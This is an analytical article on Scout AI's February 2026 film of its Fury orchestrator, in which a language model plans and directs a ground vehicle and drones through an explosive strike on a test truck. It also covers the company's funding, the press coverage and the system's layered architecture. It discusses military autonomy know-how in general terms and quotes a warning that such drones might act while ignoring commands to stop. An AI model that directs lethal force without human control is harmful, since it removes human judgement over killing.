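# Scout AI's Fury demonstration of February 2026: a language model directing combat drones

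## What are Scout AI and Fury?

In February 2026 Scout AI, a defence startup in Sunnyvale, California, released a film in which a commander gives software an order in ordinary English. The software draws up a plan, waits for the commander to approve it, and then directs a ground vehicle and several drones through a mission that ends in a strike on a target vehicle. Scout AI (2026) says it filmed the mission in Central California on real hardware, "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating".

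The software is called the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, or Fury Orchestrator. Scout AI uses "Fury" alone as the name for its family of AI models for military vehicles. This family is unrelated to arms maker Anduril's better-known Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft that the US Air Force now designates the FQ-44A, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

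### Vehicles, orders and models

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a car, buggy or tracked machine with nobody aboard. An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) is a drone. Military writers also use "uncrewed aerial system" (UAS), which includes the control station and radio link as well as the aircraft.

Most current unmanned vehicles need either one operator each or a mission programmed in advance, with little room to adapt, according to Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare*. Flying ten drones by hand therefore takes ten pilots, while programming a mission in advance requires someone to guess what the vehicle will meet.

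Commanders give orders and track their forces through command and control (C2) systems, such as radios, digital maps and headquarters screens. An orchestrator is software that sits between those systems and the vehicles. It turns one person's order into coordinated instructions for a group, which may mix ground vehicles and drones from different makers. In January 2026, five weeks before Scout AI's film came out, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced a $100 million prize contest for orchestrators (DIU 2026).

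Scout AI says its approach differs from older military robotics in where the plan comes from. Scripted automation follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. A scripted drone might fly to three map coordinates in turn, photograph each one, and return if its battery falls below 20%. It can respond only to situations the programmer anticipated. If the truck it was sent to photograph has driven away and the program doesn't cover that case, the drone photographs the empty location anyway.

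The alternative is to give the software a goal and let it work out the steps. For example, researchers at the University of Michigan want one person to run ten or more autonomous vehicles without spelling out a task for each. They propose that a language model take a short command such as "scout the right flank behind the tree line" and expand it into detailed instructions, perhaps telling one vehicle to move up and cover another. The appeal is that nobody has to write those instructions in advance, but this also means an engineer cannot find out what the vehicles will do by reading the code beforehand.

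A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by issuing commands to tools or other systems, using the result of each command to choose the next. Coding agents do this with files and test programs, and Scout AI aims to do it with trucks and drones.

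A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs actions for a robot. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* how engineers make one. They start with a model that already handles pictures and text together, then train it further on many recordings that match a written instruction in time with the robot's camera footage and instrument readings. A single recording might pair the words "keep left of the barn" with twenty seconds of video and the steering and throttle readings from the same period. With enough recordings, the model can produce plausible steering for a barn that wasn't in any of them.

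Collecting such recordings is much of the work. Flaherty reports that Scout AI's engineers use a cloud tool from the company Nominal to store spoken notes from field tests as text and automatically match them to video and vehicle data from the same moment.

The name Fury covers both driving a vehicle and planning for several vehicles at once. A VLA model aboard the vehicle does the driving, using camera images to operate the controls, and the Fury Orchestrator does the planning. Nearly everything Scout AI announced in 2025, including its Army work, concerned driving. The company first showed the planning publicly in the February 2026 film.

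### A driving company first

Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout AI in August 2024. Adcock, the chief executive, came from technology private equity and sat on the board of Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. Otis, the chief technology officer, had been head of data science at Uber's self-driving unit and then a founding engineer and director of autonomy at Kodiak Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Scout AI's early product looks a lot like his earlier self-driving work, but for a military customer.

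The company worked without publicity until 16 April 2025, when it announced $15 million in seed funding. Align Ventures and Booz Allen Ventures, the investment arm of the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, led the round. In the announcement, Scout AI (2025) described Fury as a VLA model that could run on as little as one off-the-shelf camera and a low-power chip, and could keep working where an enemy had cut off communications and GPS. The company also introduced two prototypes, a ground vehicle named G01 and a drone named A01, which it said were already operating autonomously at its proving grounds in the Santa Cruz Mountains. It reported two Department of Defense contracts but did not give their value.

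In Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital*, James Gadea of Booz Allen Ventures gave two reasons for Booz Allen's investment in Scout AI. He argued that VLA models cope better with the many rare battlefield situations that programmers don't list in advance, and that they let soldiers direct a robot by text or voice. The second reason is easy to accept, but the first is a claim about performance, and an investor's confidence is weak evidence for it.

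New Atlas likewise describes Fury as relying mainly on simple cameras. This design choice has a military purpose. Radar and lidar, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use, send out energy that an enemy with the right receiver can detect, while a camera only takes in light. The drawback is that the software has to work out distance and terrain from pictures alone, with no second kind of sensor to correct it.

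The Scout AI contract with the most public information dates from August 2025, when the US Army hired Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI to fit their self-driving software to its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck for carrying soldiers. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) puts the three agreements' combined value at about $15.5 million and says that soldiers were to try out the prototypes in May 2026. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* confirms that the agreements run for 16 months.

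In its own announcement, Scout AI (2025) described the same award more grandly, as "a major contract", and added that after the 16 months the Army may buy units worth up to $150 million. The Army may never make that purchase, and the maximum is nearly ten times what all three companies were to receive combined. In its statement, the Army did not mention such a purchase and said only that the trials will inform later decisions.

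Scout AI says that Textron Systems, an established defence manufacturer, leads the work of fitting the system to the vehicle. It says Edge Case Research checks the safety case, which is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Scout AI supplies Fury, which it describes as "fully learned", meaning that one trained system turns camera images into driving, in place of separate hand-written modules for spotting obstacles, choosing a path and steering.

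A second ground vehicle, a small UGV called NOMAD from Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions, followed in September 2025. Scout AI (2025) said that NOMAD's Fury hardware was more than 90% smaller than earlier versions and that the vehicle ran the company's fastest model so far. Defense and Munitions reports that NOMAD can drive beyond its operator's line of sight or follow a soldier at a safe distance. Scout AI also demonstrated Fury on a Hendrick vehicle for the Army's xTechOverWatch competition, and the company was one of 20 winners, according to Washington Technology's *Scout AI fetches $100M in Series A capital* (2026).

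By the end of 2025, Scout AI had a driving model, two prototypes of its own, and two vehicles from other suppliers to put the model on. It was also becoming a different kind of company. In April 2025, Defense One had described it as a maker of both vehicles and software that planned to spend part of its seed money on manufacturing capacity. A year later, it was distinguishing itself from companies that manufacture and integrate, and calling itself a "frontier AI lab for war".

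### The money and the claims

That phrase comes from the announcement of 29 April 2026, which IC News carried. Scout AI had raised a further $100 million in a Series A (the round that usually follows seed money) led by Align Ventures and Draper Associates. Defense Daily's *Unmanned Warfare Frontier Model Developer Scout AI Raises $100 Million* reports that the money was meant to speed up work on the model and hire engineers. Adcock also used the announcement to recruit, saying, "Some AI companies are stepping back from defense. We're stepping up". The company had 34 employees at the time.

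Scout AI also said that in its first year it had booked $11 million in contracts with the Department of War, the name the US government now uses for the Department of Defense. Booked contracts are signed contracts, so the figure does not show how much the government had paid, and Defence Blog overreaches in treating it as revenue. The period it covers is also unclear, because the company lists its public strike demonstration among the achievements of the same "first year", although that film came out 18 months after the founding. The Army agreement is probably a large part of the total. An equal third of the $15.5 million would be a little over $5 million, but the Army did not say how it divided the money.

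Set the $11 million beside the $115 million that the company had by then raised from investors in its two announced rounds. Investors had put in roughly ten dollars for every dollar of government business. There is nothing odd about that in a young technology company, but it does mean that the size of the Series A measures what investors expect of military AI much more than what the military has bought. (The $100 million from investors is also easy to confuse with the Pentagon's $100 million prize contest. They are separate sums, and the coincidence means nothing.)

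In *Building the Robotic Foundation Model for Defense*, Adcock and Otis describe Scout AI's mission as enabling "the largest robot army in the world" for the US military, and they present Fury as a model for machines on land, in the air, at sea and in space. So far, the vehicles the company has announced by name are ground vehicles and one drone, with none for sea or space.

In its April announcement, Scout AI lists the unveiling of Ox, "its C2-based autonomous vehicle orchestrator", among its achievements. That description also fits the Fury Orchestrator, but the company did not mention Ox when it released the film in February, and it did not mention the Fury Orchestrator by name in April. Ox may be a new name for the same software, or a product based on it that Scout AI means to sell. It may instead be the part that the commander sees, since the February release also mentions a C2 interface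 for entering the order. The company does not appear to have explained the connection, and it would be unwise to assume that customers who buy Ox would get what the film shows.

Public information seems to be scarce after April 2026. If the Army has published results from the soldier trials planned for May, or if Scout AI has announced another contract or product, the news drew little attention. The 16-month Army agreement ends at the end of December 2026, and the purchase of up to $150 million will not come up for decision until then.

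## What happened in the demonstration?

Scout AI released a film of the demonstration on 18 February 2026, along with a written announcement. In the film, one ground vehicle carries drones towards a target, the drones search for it, and one of them blows up a truck. Most coverage was based on the film and the announcement, and no outlet appears to have had a reporter at the site.

Scout AI's written announcement mentions a "target vehicle" and a damage assessment at the end of the mission, but never a strike or an explosion. Ten weeks later, in a funding announcement that Intelligence Community News carried, the company called the same mission a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents". The details of the attack come from the film and from the outlets that described it.

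### From the order to the explosion

The mission began when a commander gave the software an objective through Scout AI's command-and-control interface. The company's announcement does not quote the order, but TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield* gives an example of the kind of order involved: send a vehicle to a certain spot and launch drones to strike a certain target. If the real order was that specific, the commander had already set the outline of the mission, and the software only had to work out the details.

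According to Scout AI, the Fury Orchestrator then wrote a plan and submitted it to the commander, who had to approve it before anything moved. Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* also says a human gave the "green light". NextGenDefense describes nearly the reverse, with the software verifying the plan and confirming the human's orders, and doesn't mention that a person had to approve the plan. Scout AI's account is more trustworthy because the company knows its own product and is more specific.

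Scout AI says that after the approval, the software sent each vehicle its task in ordinary language. The ground vehicle drove off first. It reached its waypoint within minutes, according to TechSpot, which draws on an interview Adcock gave to another outlet. TechEBlog mentions a dirt road, and NextGenDefense has pictures of the vehicle moving through forest and of a drone riding on top of it. NextGenDefense says the vehicle was heading for a hidden position.

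TechSpot, TechEBlog and NextGenDefense all report that the drones took off from the ground vehicle, though Scout AI's announcement doesn't describe the launch. NextGenDefense also reports that the drones shared sensor data as they searched.

One drone then identified the target, which TechSpot describes as an unarmed truck used for testing. It is not clear whether the truck was moving. TechEBlog writes that a drone attacked "once the truck arrived", which suggests it drove into view, but no other report mentions movement and the wording may be imprecise. A parked truck would have been much easier to find and hit.

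Scout AI puts the most emphasis on what happened after the drone found the truck. The company says the software then redirected the supporting vehicles, changed their tasks and put the following actions in order. The company doesn't specify which vehicle received which new task. The best clue is NextGenDefense's description of one drone attacking while another kept watch from above. If that was the retasking, it may have been as simple as telling the second drone to hold back and point its camera at the truck, but it could also have been more elaborate.

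TechSpot and TechEBlog both report that the attacking drone flew into the truck and set off its explosive on impact. TechSpot writes that the drone had received "computational clearance" to detonate and that no person intervened in real time. This does not make clear whether someone had authorised the strike beforehand.

The mission ended with a battle damage assessment, a check of what an attack did to its target. NextGenDefense says the drone that had been keeping watch made the report, which is plausible because the other drone had just blown itself up. Scout AI did not include the findings in its announcement. TechSpot says the strike destroyed the truck, and New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* includes a still of the strike. The Tampa Free Press calls the assessment "successful", but an assessment can be successful even if the truck survives.

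### Where the accounts differ

Reporters disagree about whether the commander spoke or typed. Scout AI says only that the order was given in natural language through the interface. NextGenDefense says the commander used "only voice commands", and its caption for one image from the film says the software is interpreting spoken commands. New Atlas refers to "simple verbal orders", which could mean either speech or words in general. TechSpot says that someone "entered" a command phrase. TechEBlog calls the instruction "written", but a few lines later says that a commander "types or speaks".

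The most likely explanation is that the interface accepts both spoken and typed orders, and that the film includes a spoken order which also appears as text. With speech, the software has to recognize the words correctly before it can plan, and a noisy vehicle or a bad microphone could make it confuse one place name with another. Typing removes that source of error, but it is slower and requires free hands.

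The best estimate is that two drones took part, but the number is not certain. Scout AI says "multiple". TechEBlog says two, both armed, but also writes that after one drone found the truck, the software rerouted "the others", which suggests more than two. NextGenDefense's account implies at least two, one to attack and one to watch. If both drones carried explosives, no account explains what happened to the second charge.

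There was almost certainly one ground vehicle. Scout AI, Flaherty, TechSpot and TechEBlog all report one, and a company selling software for large fleets has no reason to understate the size of its own. NextGenDefense, the Tampa Free Press and The Defense Post's *Scout AI Pulls Off Live Drone Strike Using Natural-Language AI Commands* report more than one. iHLS's *Say the Word—and the Drones Move* repeats the spoken order, the several ground vehicles and the drone on overwatch, but it names NextGenDefense as a source, so it adds no independent support for any of these details.

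The exact location is unclear. Scout AI says it was in Central California, which probably rules out the proving grounds in the Santa Cruz Mountains that it described in 2025. Its job advertisement for a *Field Operations Lead* seeks someone in Paso Robles, a town in that region roughly halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles, to run tests of ground vehicles and drones at "our test site". The company may have shot the film there, but the advertisement doesn't prove it.

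TechSpot calls the event a "closed military test", but Scout AI does not. The company uses the phrase "live operations", which here seems to mean that real vehicles were running, not that they were in combat. Neither source names a base, a unit or an officer who took part. Scout AI may well have used military land, since it needed somewhere to set off explosives, but that would not mean the military ran the test or judged the result. Until someone names a military participant, it is safer to call the event a company demonstration.

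### What "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating" means

Scout AI makes three denials in its description of the filming, quoted in the previous section. All three may be true, but each covers less than a casual reader might think.

"Without scripted control" rules out a pre-programmed mission, but not a planned demonstration. Scout AI presumably chose the ground, put the truck there, loaded the explosive and knew roughly what order the commander would give. The company could also have rehearsed the whole mission many times without making the phrase untrue.

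The denial of computer-generated imagery means that the vehicles, the truck and the explosion were real. It doesn't rule out editing or the use of shots from more than one run. NextGenDefense's stills from the film show the software's interpretations in panels beside the camera view, so someone designed a display for the audience, whether it ran live or was added afterwards.

The phrase "manual operating" is unclear, and outlets changed its meaning when they reworded it. The Tampa Free Press took it to exclude "joystick" piloting, which is probably what Scout AI meant. Flaherty wrote "without scripted control or manual intervention", which would also exclude a person briefly taking over to avoid an obstacle. TechEBlog wrote that there was no "constant human steering", which would allow a good deal of intermittent steering. Scout AI says that a human operator stayed in the loop for supervision,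 but it doesn't say whether that operator ever intervened.

### How the press received it

Most outlets repeated the company's account with little checking. The Defense Post wrote that Scout AI had "pulled off a live-fire demo" and listed the denials as plain facts. The Tampa Free Press went further than the company, saying that the software ensures that the robots "never drift from the commander's original intent" and that the damage assessment proved the system could follow a mission from start to finish. Scout AI had claimed only that the software issues updated instructions to keep the vehicles aligned with the commander's objectives, which suggests that they do sometimes drift.

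TechSpot's coverage was more careful. It reports that Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the US needs to adopt AI for defence to stay competitive but will find it difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. He points out that the civilian versions sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping. TechSpot also reports that Scout AI estimated the system needed at least another year of development, which means it would be ready to deploy no earlier than about February 2027. That is a more modest claim than most of the headlines made.

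New Atlas was the most openly sceptical, although the same article says that Fury, if it works as advertised, could change the battlefield as much as the rifle or the telegraph did. It warns that drones built like office AI systems might "wander off into fantasy land", inventing plans and carrying them out while the commander shouts at them to stop. It offers no evidence that Fury has done this, but cites earlier weapons that disappointed their makers, including the dogs that the Soviet army trained to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers had used Soviet tanks, and the dogs' first combat deployment ended disastrously.

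The dogs New Atlas joked about had learned what their trainers showed them, which wasn't what the trainers wanted them to learn, and nobody found out until the conditions changed. Engineers who train models on recordings from one test site face the same problem. A drone that finds a truck on a dry Californian hillside may have learned to recognise trucks anywhere, or only on hillsides like that one.

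### What Scout AI did not publish

Scout AI does not appear to have said how many times it tried the demonstration, which is the most important missing number. The film may show the first attempt or the best of many. The company also has not described any failures, such as a drone that missed, a plan that the commander rejected or a vehicle that got stuck.

It did not give a filming date either. The Tampa Free Press says the demonstration took place "this week", but that is probably the date of the announcement, and filming could have happened days or months earlier. Such software changes quickly, so the version in the film may be well behind what the company has now.

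The makers of the vehicles are also unknown. The ground vehicle could be Scout AI's own G01 prototype, Hendrick's NOMAD or something else. One of Scout AI's main claims for its software is that it can run mixed fleets, and TechEBlog says the demonstration showed that it can handle vehicles "from various manufacturers". If Scout AI built both the ground vehicle and the drone, the film shows a mixed fleet but not that the software works with other companies' machines, which is harder.

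Scout AI says its software can work with degraded communications, meaning weak, patchy or jammed radio links. It does not say that anyone weakened or jammed the links during filming, so the claim describes the product rather than a result of the demonstration.

Scout AI's announcement also omits the safety arrangements, including who could stop the drone, how quickly, and whether a safety pilot stood by with a controller. Somebody must have planned for a failure, since a drone with a live explosive was choosing its path near cameras and possibly a film crew. The Paso Robles job advertisement gives some idea of the company's normal practice. It describes field teams of operators, engineers and technicians under a lead who is "the on-site decision maker" and who coordinates the "timing, positioning, and tasking" of ground vehicles and drones. Scout AI gives the Fury Orchestrator nearly the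 same duties. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because much of the job is collecting training data, and test ranges need people in charge whatever the software can do. Still, it would be useful to know how many people were present off camera.

Scout AI could probably answer most of these questions from its own files. If its engineers recorded this mission with Nominal, the tool they use for field tests, the company has a log of when the order was entered, what each vehicle did next and whether anyone touched the controls.

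## How does an order become vehicle commands?

A log like that would record an order passing through several layers of software before any vehicle moved. Scout AI does not appear to have published a technical paper on the Fury Orchestrator, so outsiders know about those layers only from the company's announcement and press reports. But universities and other companies have published detailed descriptions of similar systems, and these show that most of what Scout AI describes is now ordinary engineering.

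### A large model to plan, smaller ones to drive

According to TechSpot, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and assigned parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters aboard the ground vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model sent commands to its machine's existing drive system or flight controller, which did the steering. Sacra's *Scout AI*, an investor research profile, gives the same sizes and adds that the large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer on site that has no outside connection. Scout AI's announcement doesn't give the models' sizes, so these figures are second-hand.

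Parameters are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts them. The computer has to hold them in fast memory while the model runs. At two bytes each, a common format, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre chips. Ten billion take up 20 gigabytes, still a lot for a small vehicle. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) describes a ground robot whose graphics card has 20 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size would leave no room for camera images or anything else. The team's drone carried a smaller computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX.

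Engineers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At half a byte each, 10 billion parameters need only 5 gigabytes. Scout AI presumably does something like this if its drones really carry models that large. Most recent VLA models are smaller, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a newer group has under one billion, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey of 89 works, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

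The main reason to keep a large model is that small ones plan worse. Ravichandran's team trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, then gave both models eleven short missions to plan. GPT-4o planned all of them correctly, while the small model got 72.7% right. Without the training, the small model got 9.2%. Both models are old now, but large models still plan better than small ones.

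Speed is the other reason for having layers. An autopilot corrects a drone's balance hundreds of times a second. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) measured that a language model takes between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds to make a typical decision, so a drone that waited for one before each correction would crash. VLA models fall in between, computing a few times a second. Each time, they output a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out until the next sequence arrives.

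The best evidence for having one model give orders and others fly comes from the South Korean company NAVER Cloud. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an AI model to control four simulated drones. In the first, the model flew all four itself. In the second, it wrote orders for four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model for robots, each flying one drone. All nine off-the-shelf models succeeded more often when giving orders than when flying the drones directly. With the most capable models, the fleet made about 8 moves a minute when one model flew all four drones and 29 when it delegated.

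Park and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on flying data. The training made it much better at flying, but when commanding missions, it succeeded in only 3.3% of them. A company that wants both skills therefore has good reason to use two models. Flaherty and New Atlas confuse the two roles when they describe Fury's orchestrator as a VLA model. A VLA model normally controls one robot, while the orchestrator plans for several, although the name Fury covers both.

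### The planning cycle

The steps of the February mission (order, plan, approval, tasks and revisions) also appear in several published systems.

Language models have improved the interpretation of orders more than any other step. Older voice control matched a small set of phrases, such as "take off" or "scan area", to fixed functions, according to *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025). A language model can work out what an order implies even if nobody listed that order beforehand. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator writes one sentence asking to check some houses because one may be on fire. The system sends out several drones and returns pictures and locations of anything they find. It is also useful if the software can recognise orders that are too vague to plan from. For such orders, *One For All* (2025), which plans for farm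 robots, returns a message saying it did not understand the order instead of a plan.

To draft a plan, the model needs information about the available vehicles, their abilities and the terrain. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar in which an engineer lists the robots' abilities in a configuration file. The planning model classifies each job by whether the robots can do it separately, in sequence, in close coordination or not at all, then assigns the parts to the robots.

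Language models sometimes propose steps that make no sense, so careful designers check the plan with ordinary code before anything moves. SPINE, the planner that Ravichandran and colleagues used, checks whether each step has the right inputs, whether the robot can reach the destination on its current map and whether the path is clear. If a step fails, the checker returns a written explanation and the model tries again. Scout AI says that the Fury Orchestrator "enforces" limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and operational authorities. It doesn't say whether separate code does this or whether the model only has instructions to respect the limits. This matters because separate code can block a forbidden command whatever the model writes.

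Asking a person to approve the plan is also common. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Danish researchers built for firefighting and site security. One AI agent splits an order into sub-tasks, and another prepares the drone movements, which the operator previews and confirms.

Once the vehicles set off, they send back telemetry (readings such as position, speed and battery level). Scout AI says its software continuously combines telemetry, video and data from the command system into one shared picture. A language model, however, gets such readings only at intervals. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system in which the model has to request each reading. The software adds the answer to the text the model works from, so the model's information gets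 older between requests.

Researchers had already shown the last step, revising the plan, on real robots. Borate and colleagues told a four-legged robot to carry an object across a room, then deliberately knocked the object off its back midway. The planning model interrupted a second robot, which had an arm, and sent it to help. It also commanded the four-legged robot to sit, because the arm could not reach its back while it stood. Both robots then finished their original jobs. This worked in nine of ten trials; in the other, the steps were in the wrong order. The same logic applies on a Californian hillside, though the small robots and flat floor made this test easier.

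### Tool definitions and JSON

Each vehicle accepts a fixed set of requests through its application programming interface (API), not orders in prose. These requests are often written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs labels with values. A tool definition describes one such request to a language model. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard, the definition consists of a name, a description in words and a formal list of the inputs the request needs, as *DADL* (2026) explains. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and ordinary software sends the request. Coding agents now use tools this way routinely. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on chip-design software, dates the ability to 2023.

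Ramos Silva and Burke, at the University of California, Irvine, applied the same standard to drones. Their open-source server offers 98 tools, for actions such as taking off and flying to a point, and passes the requests on in MAVLink, the language of the two main open-source autopilots. They ran 22 models through it with no code specific to any model or autopilot. With a shared standard, connecting five models to four kinds of aircraft takes nine pieces of software, one for each model and aircraft, instead of twenty, one for each pairing. The drawback is that the software sends all 98 tool descriptions, about 23,000 tokens (word fragments), to the model with every request.

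Scout AI says Fury's orchestrator reads "platform documentation and tool definitions" and writes JSON for each vehicle's API without changing the vehicle's own software. Working from tool definitions is routine, but it is less clear what the company means by documentation. Its engineers may give the model a vehicle's manual as background reading, which is easy. Or the software may work out an unfamiliar vehicle's interface from the manual alone, as New Atlas understood it, which would be much more impressive. The second reading is plausible, since researchers have built software that generates tool definitions from ordinary documentation. But the model could treat an altitude given in feet as metres, and the resulting command would still look valid. Scout AI has not described a test of its software with an unfamiliar vehicle.

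MAVLink messages are compact binary code, not JSON, so a drone that uses MAVLink needs a program to translate between the two. Iannoli and colleagues used an existing one. Scout AI hasn't said what its drones use, but for many vehicles on the market, someone would have to supply a similar translator before the orchestrator could send them commands.

According to the announcement, the orchestrator gives each vehicle its task in natural language and also writes JSON. These claims seem to conflict, but Park and colleagues show how both can be true. Their commander model writes an instruction in plain language, such as to go to the sign on the far left and read it. The model flying that drone uses the drone's camera view and outputs a JSON message containing one of four actions: go, rotate, think or finished. A simple hand-written controller turns the message into flight. If Fury works like this,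 the 10-billion-parameter model on the vehicle writes the JSON. A vehicle with no Fury model aboard would need the JSON directly from the orchestrator.

### A worked example

This example is invented and does not describe anything Fury has done. An operator running a traffic survey has one ground vehicle and two drones, and types, "Watch the road junction and report any vehicle."

The order doesn't say for how long, so the software asks, and the operator answers that an hour will do. The software finds the junction on its map, 420 metres east and 150 metres north of the ground vehicle, and drafts a plan:

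1. The ground vehicle stays where it is and serves as the landing pad.
2. Drone 1 hovers over the junction and reports each vehicle with a time and a picture.
3. Drone 2 waits on the pad and takes over when Drone 1 runs low.
4. Each drone lands with at least 20% of its battery left.

The plan must set the drones' height. A camera pointing straight down from height *h* sees a circle of radius *h* × tan(*v*/2), where *v* is the camera's angle of view. To cover everything within 40 metres of the junction's centre with a 60-degree camera, the drone has to hover at 40 / tan(30°), or about 69 metres. Language models can do this calculation, but giving them a tool for it is safer. Iannoli and colleagues built one that uses the same formula, and four of their six models covered an area more reliably when they were given ready-made positions than when they had to work out their own.

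The operator approves the plan, and the software sends Drone 1 this message:

```json
{
  "vehicle": "drone_1",
  "action": "hover_and_watch",
  "position_m": [420, 150],
  "altitude_m": 70,
  "report": "any_vehicle",
  "land_with_battery_pct": 20
}
```

Drone 1 arrives with 90% of its battery. The plan assumes that hovering and flying both use 2 percentage points a minute, that a drone needs two minutes to get home and that its relief needs three minutes to get into position. Drone 2 should therefore take off after half an hour, when Drone 1 is down to 30%. This leaves 6 points for the wait, 4 for the trip home and 20 in reserve. Together, the two drones can watch the junction for 66 minutes, which covers the hour.

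Ten minutes in, the telemetry shows Drone 1's battery at 60% instead of the planned 70%. The wind has picked up, and the drone is using 3 percentage points a minute. The software recalculates the handover. Drone 2 must now leave earlier, when Drone 1 reaches 35%, about 18 minutes into the watch, and the two drones can cover only 43 minutes of the hour. Under the revised plan, Drone 1 stays in place until Drone 2 reports that it can see the junction, because recalling Drone 1 first would leave a three-minute gap. The software must also tell the operator that the last 17 minutes will be uncovered unless someone changes a battery at the ground vehicle.

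The language model should not control the timing of these steps. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a drone in the air for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that, because a model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another request. In a good design, ordinary code runs the battery alarm and the model decides what to do when the alarm goes off.

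### How the driving model learns

In the example, the drone only has to hover. A ground vehicle on a rough track has a harder job, and this is where a VLA model comes in. For each moment in its training recordings, the model has to predict what the robot did next from the camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's own readings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, writes the aim as

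$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H} \mid \mathbf{o}_t, l)\right]$$

Here **o** is what the robot observed at time *t*, *l* is the instruction, **a** is the sequence of actions over the next *H* steps, and θ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, averaged over all the recordings, so the model mostly learns to imitate those actions.

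Nominal's *Mission Brief* gives more detail on the spoken notes that Scout AI's engineers match to the video. An operator watching a test says things like "Reverse into a K-turn" or "Steep Terrain ahead". Afterwards, engineers correct the notes' start and end times and add detail, such as that an obstacle was a pedestrian. Other staff criticise the vehicle's driving, and the company uses their judgements in further training. Operators later record what they were thinking at the time, so that the model can learn their reasoning as well as their steering.

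Short labels like these are probably more useful than a single instruction for a whole drive. *LA4VLA* (2026) similarly cuts long robot recordings into small segments, each with its own instruction. Training on reasons also has support, as Kadam and Parsa report that teaching one open model to write out its plan before acting raised its success rate by 28 percentage points. However, drivers may not remember their reasons accurately an hour later.

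Nobody outside Scout AI seems to know how much data it has. The robot model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings, and a Xiaomi model learned from more than 100,000. Ten vehicles driving eight hours a day would take 125 days to record 10,000 hours. Most of the two models' recordings show robot arms handling objects, so the totals are only a rough guide to how much a model needs to drive a truck. Variety may also matter more than quantity, as Google's tests of an early robot model, RT-1, suggested.

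Scout AI's claim that one family of models can run both ground vehicles and drones is plausible. Kadam and Parsa describe a published navigation model, NavFoM, that covers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. But Scout AI has released no test results for its own models.

### When the radio link is weak

A model that runs on a distant server is useful only while the vehicle can reach it. Ravichandran and colleagues' robots depended on GPT-4o for most of their missions, so the team had to set up relay radios around the test site and connect them to the internet by mobile network or satellite. Some missions still failed because communication was lost. Enemy jamming would make this much worse, so military designers want as many decisions as possible made on the vehicle.

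Designers can also have the vehicles send less data. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a drone and a ground robot that shared a mission over intermittent links. The ground robot sent the drone the kinds of object to look for. The drone sent back a simple map of roads and objects instead of video, and after ten minutes the whole map was 40 kilobytes. A modest video stream of 4 megabits a second carries that much in less than a tenth of a second. The drone could also store messages and carry them to a robot that was out of range. The ground robot's planner still needed a link to its language model, so the team set up relay radios for that.

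Fury's reported design fits this pattern, since it sends short written tasks to a capable model on each vehicle, which carries them out. Scout AI says the software copes with poor links, but it also describes continuous video feeds, which are the first thing lost on a poor link. These claims can both be true if the system runs without video when it has to, but the planner then has less information and revises its plans less well.

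Suppose the link fails during the traffic survey. Drone 1 can still watch the junction and fly home when its battery runs low. But its warning never reaches the planner, so Drone 2 stays on the pad unless somebody gave it a rule for this case, such as taking off after half an hour. With the wind, even that would be too late. Vehicles can carry out an existing plan when communication breaks, but they can't easily make a new one together unless they can still communicate with each other or one of them carries its own planner. Scout AI hasn't said whether Fury does either.

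### What hand-written rules still do better

The contrast that Scout AI draws between Fury and scripted automation holds only for the upper layers, which are the only ones the company has replaced. The flight controllers and drive systems that Fury leaves unchanged contain plenty of hand-written code, as would the checks and timers that a careful builder would put around the models.

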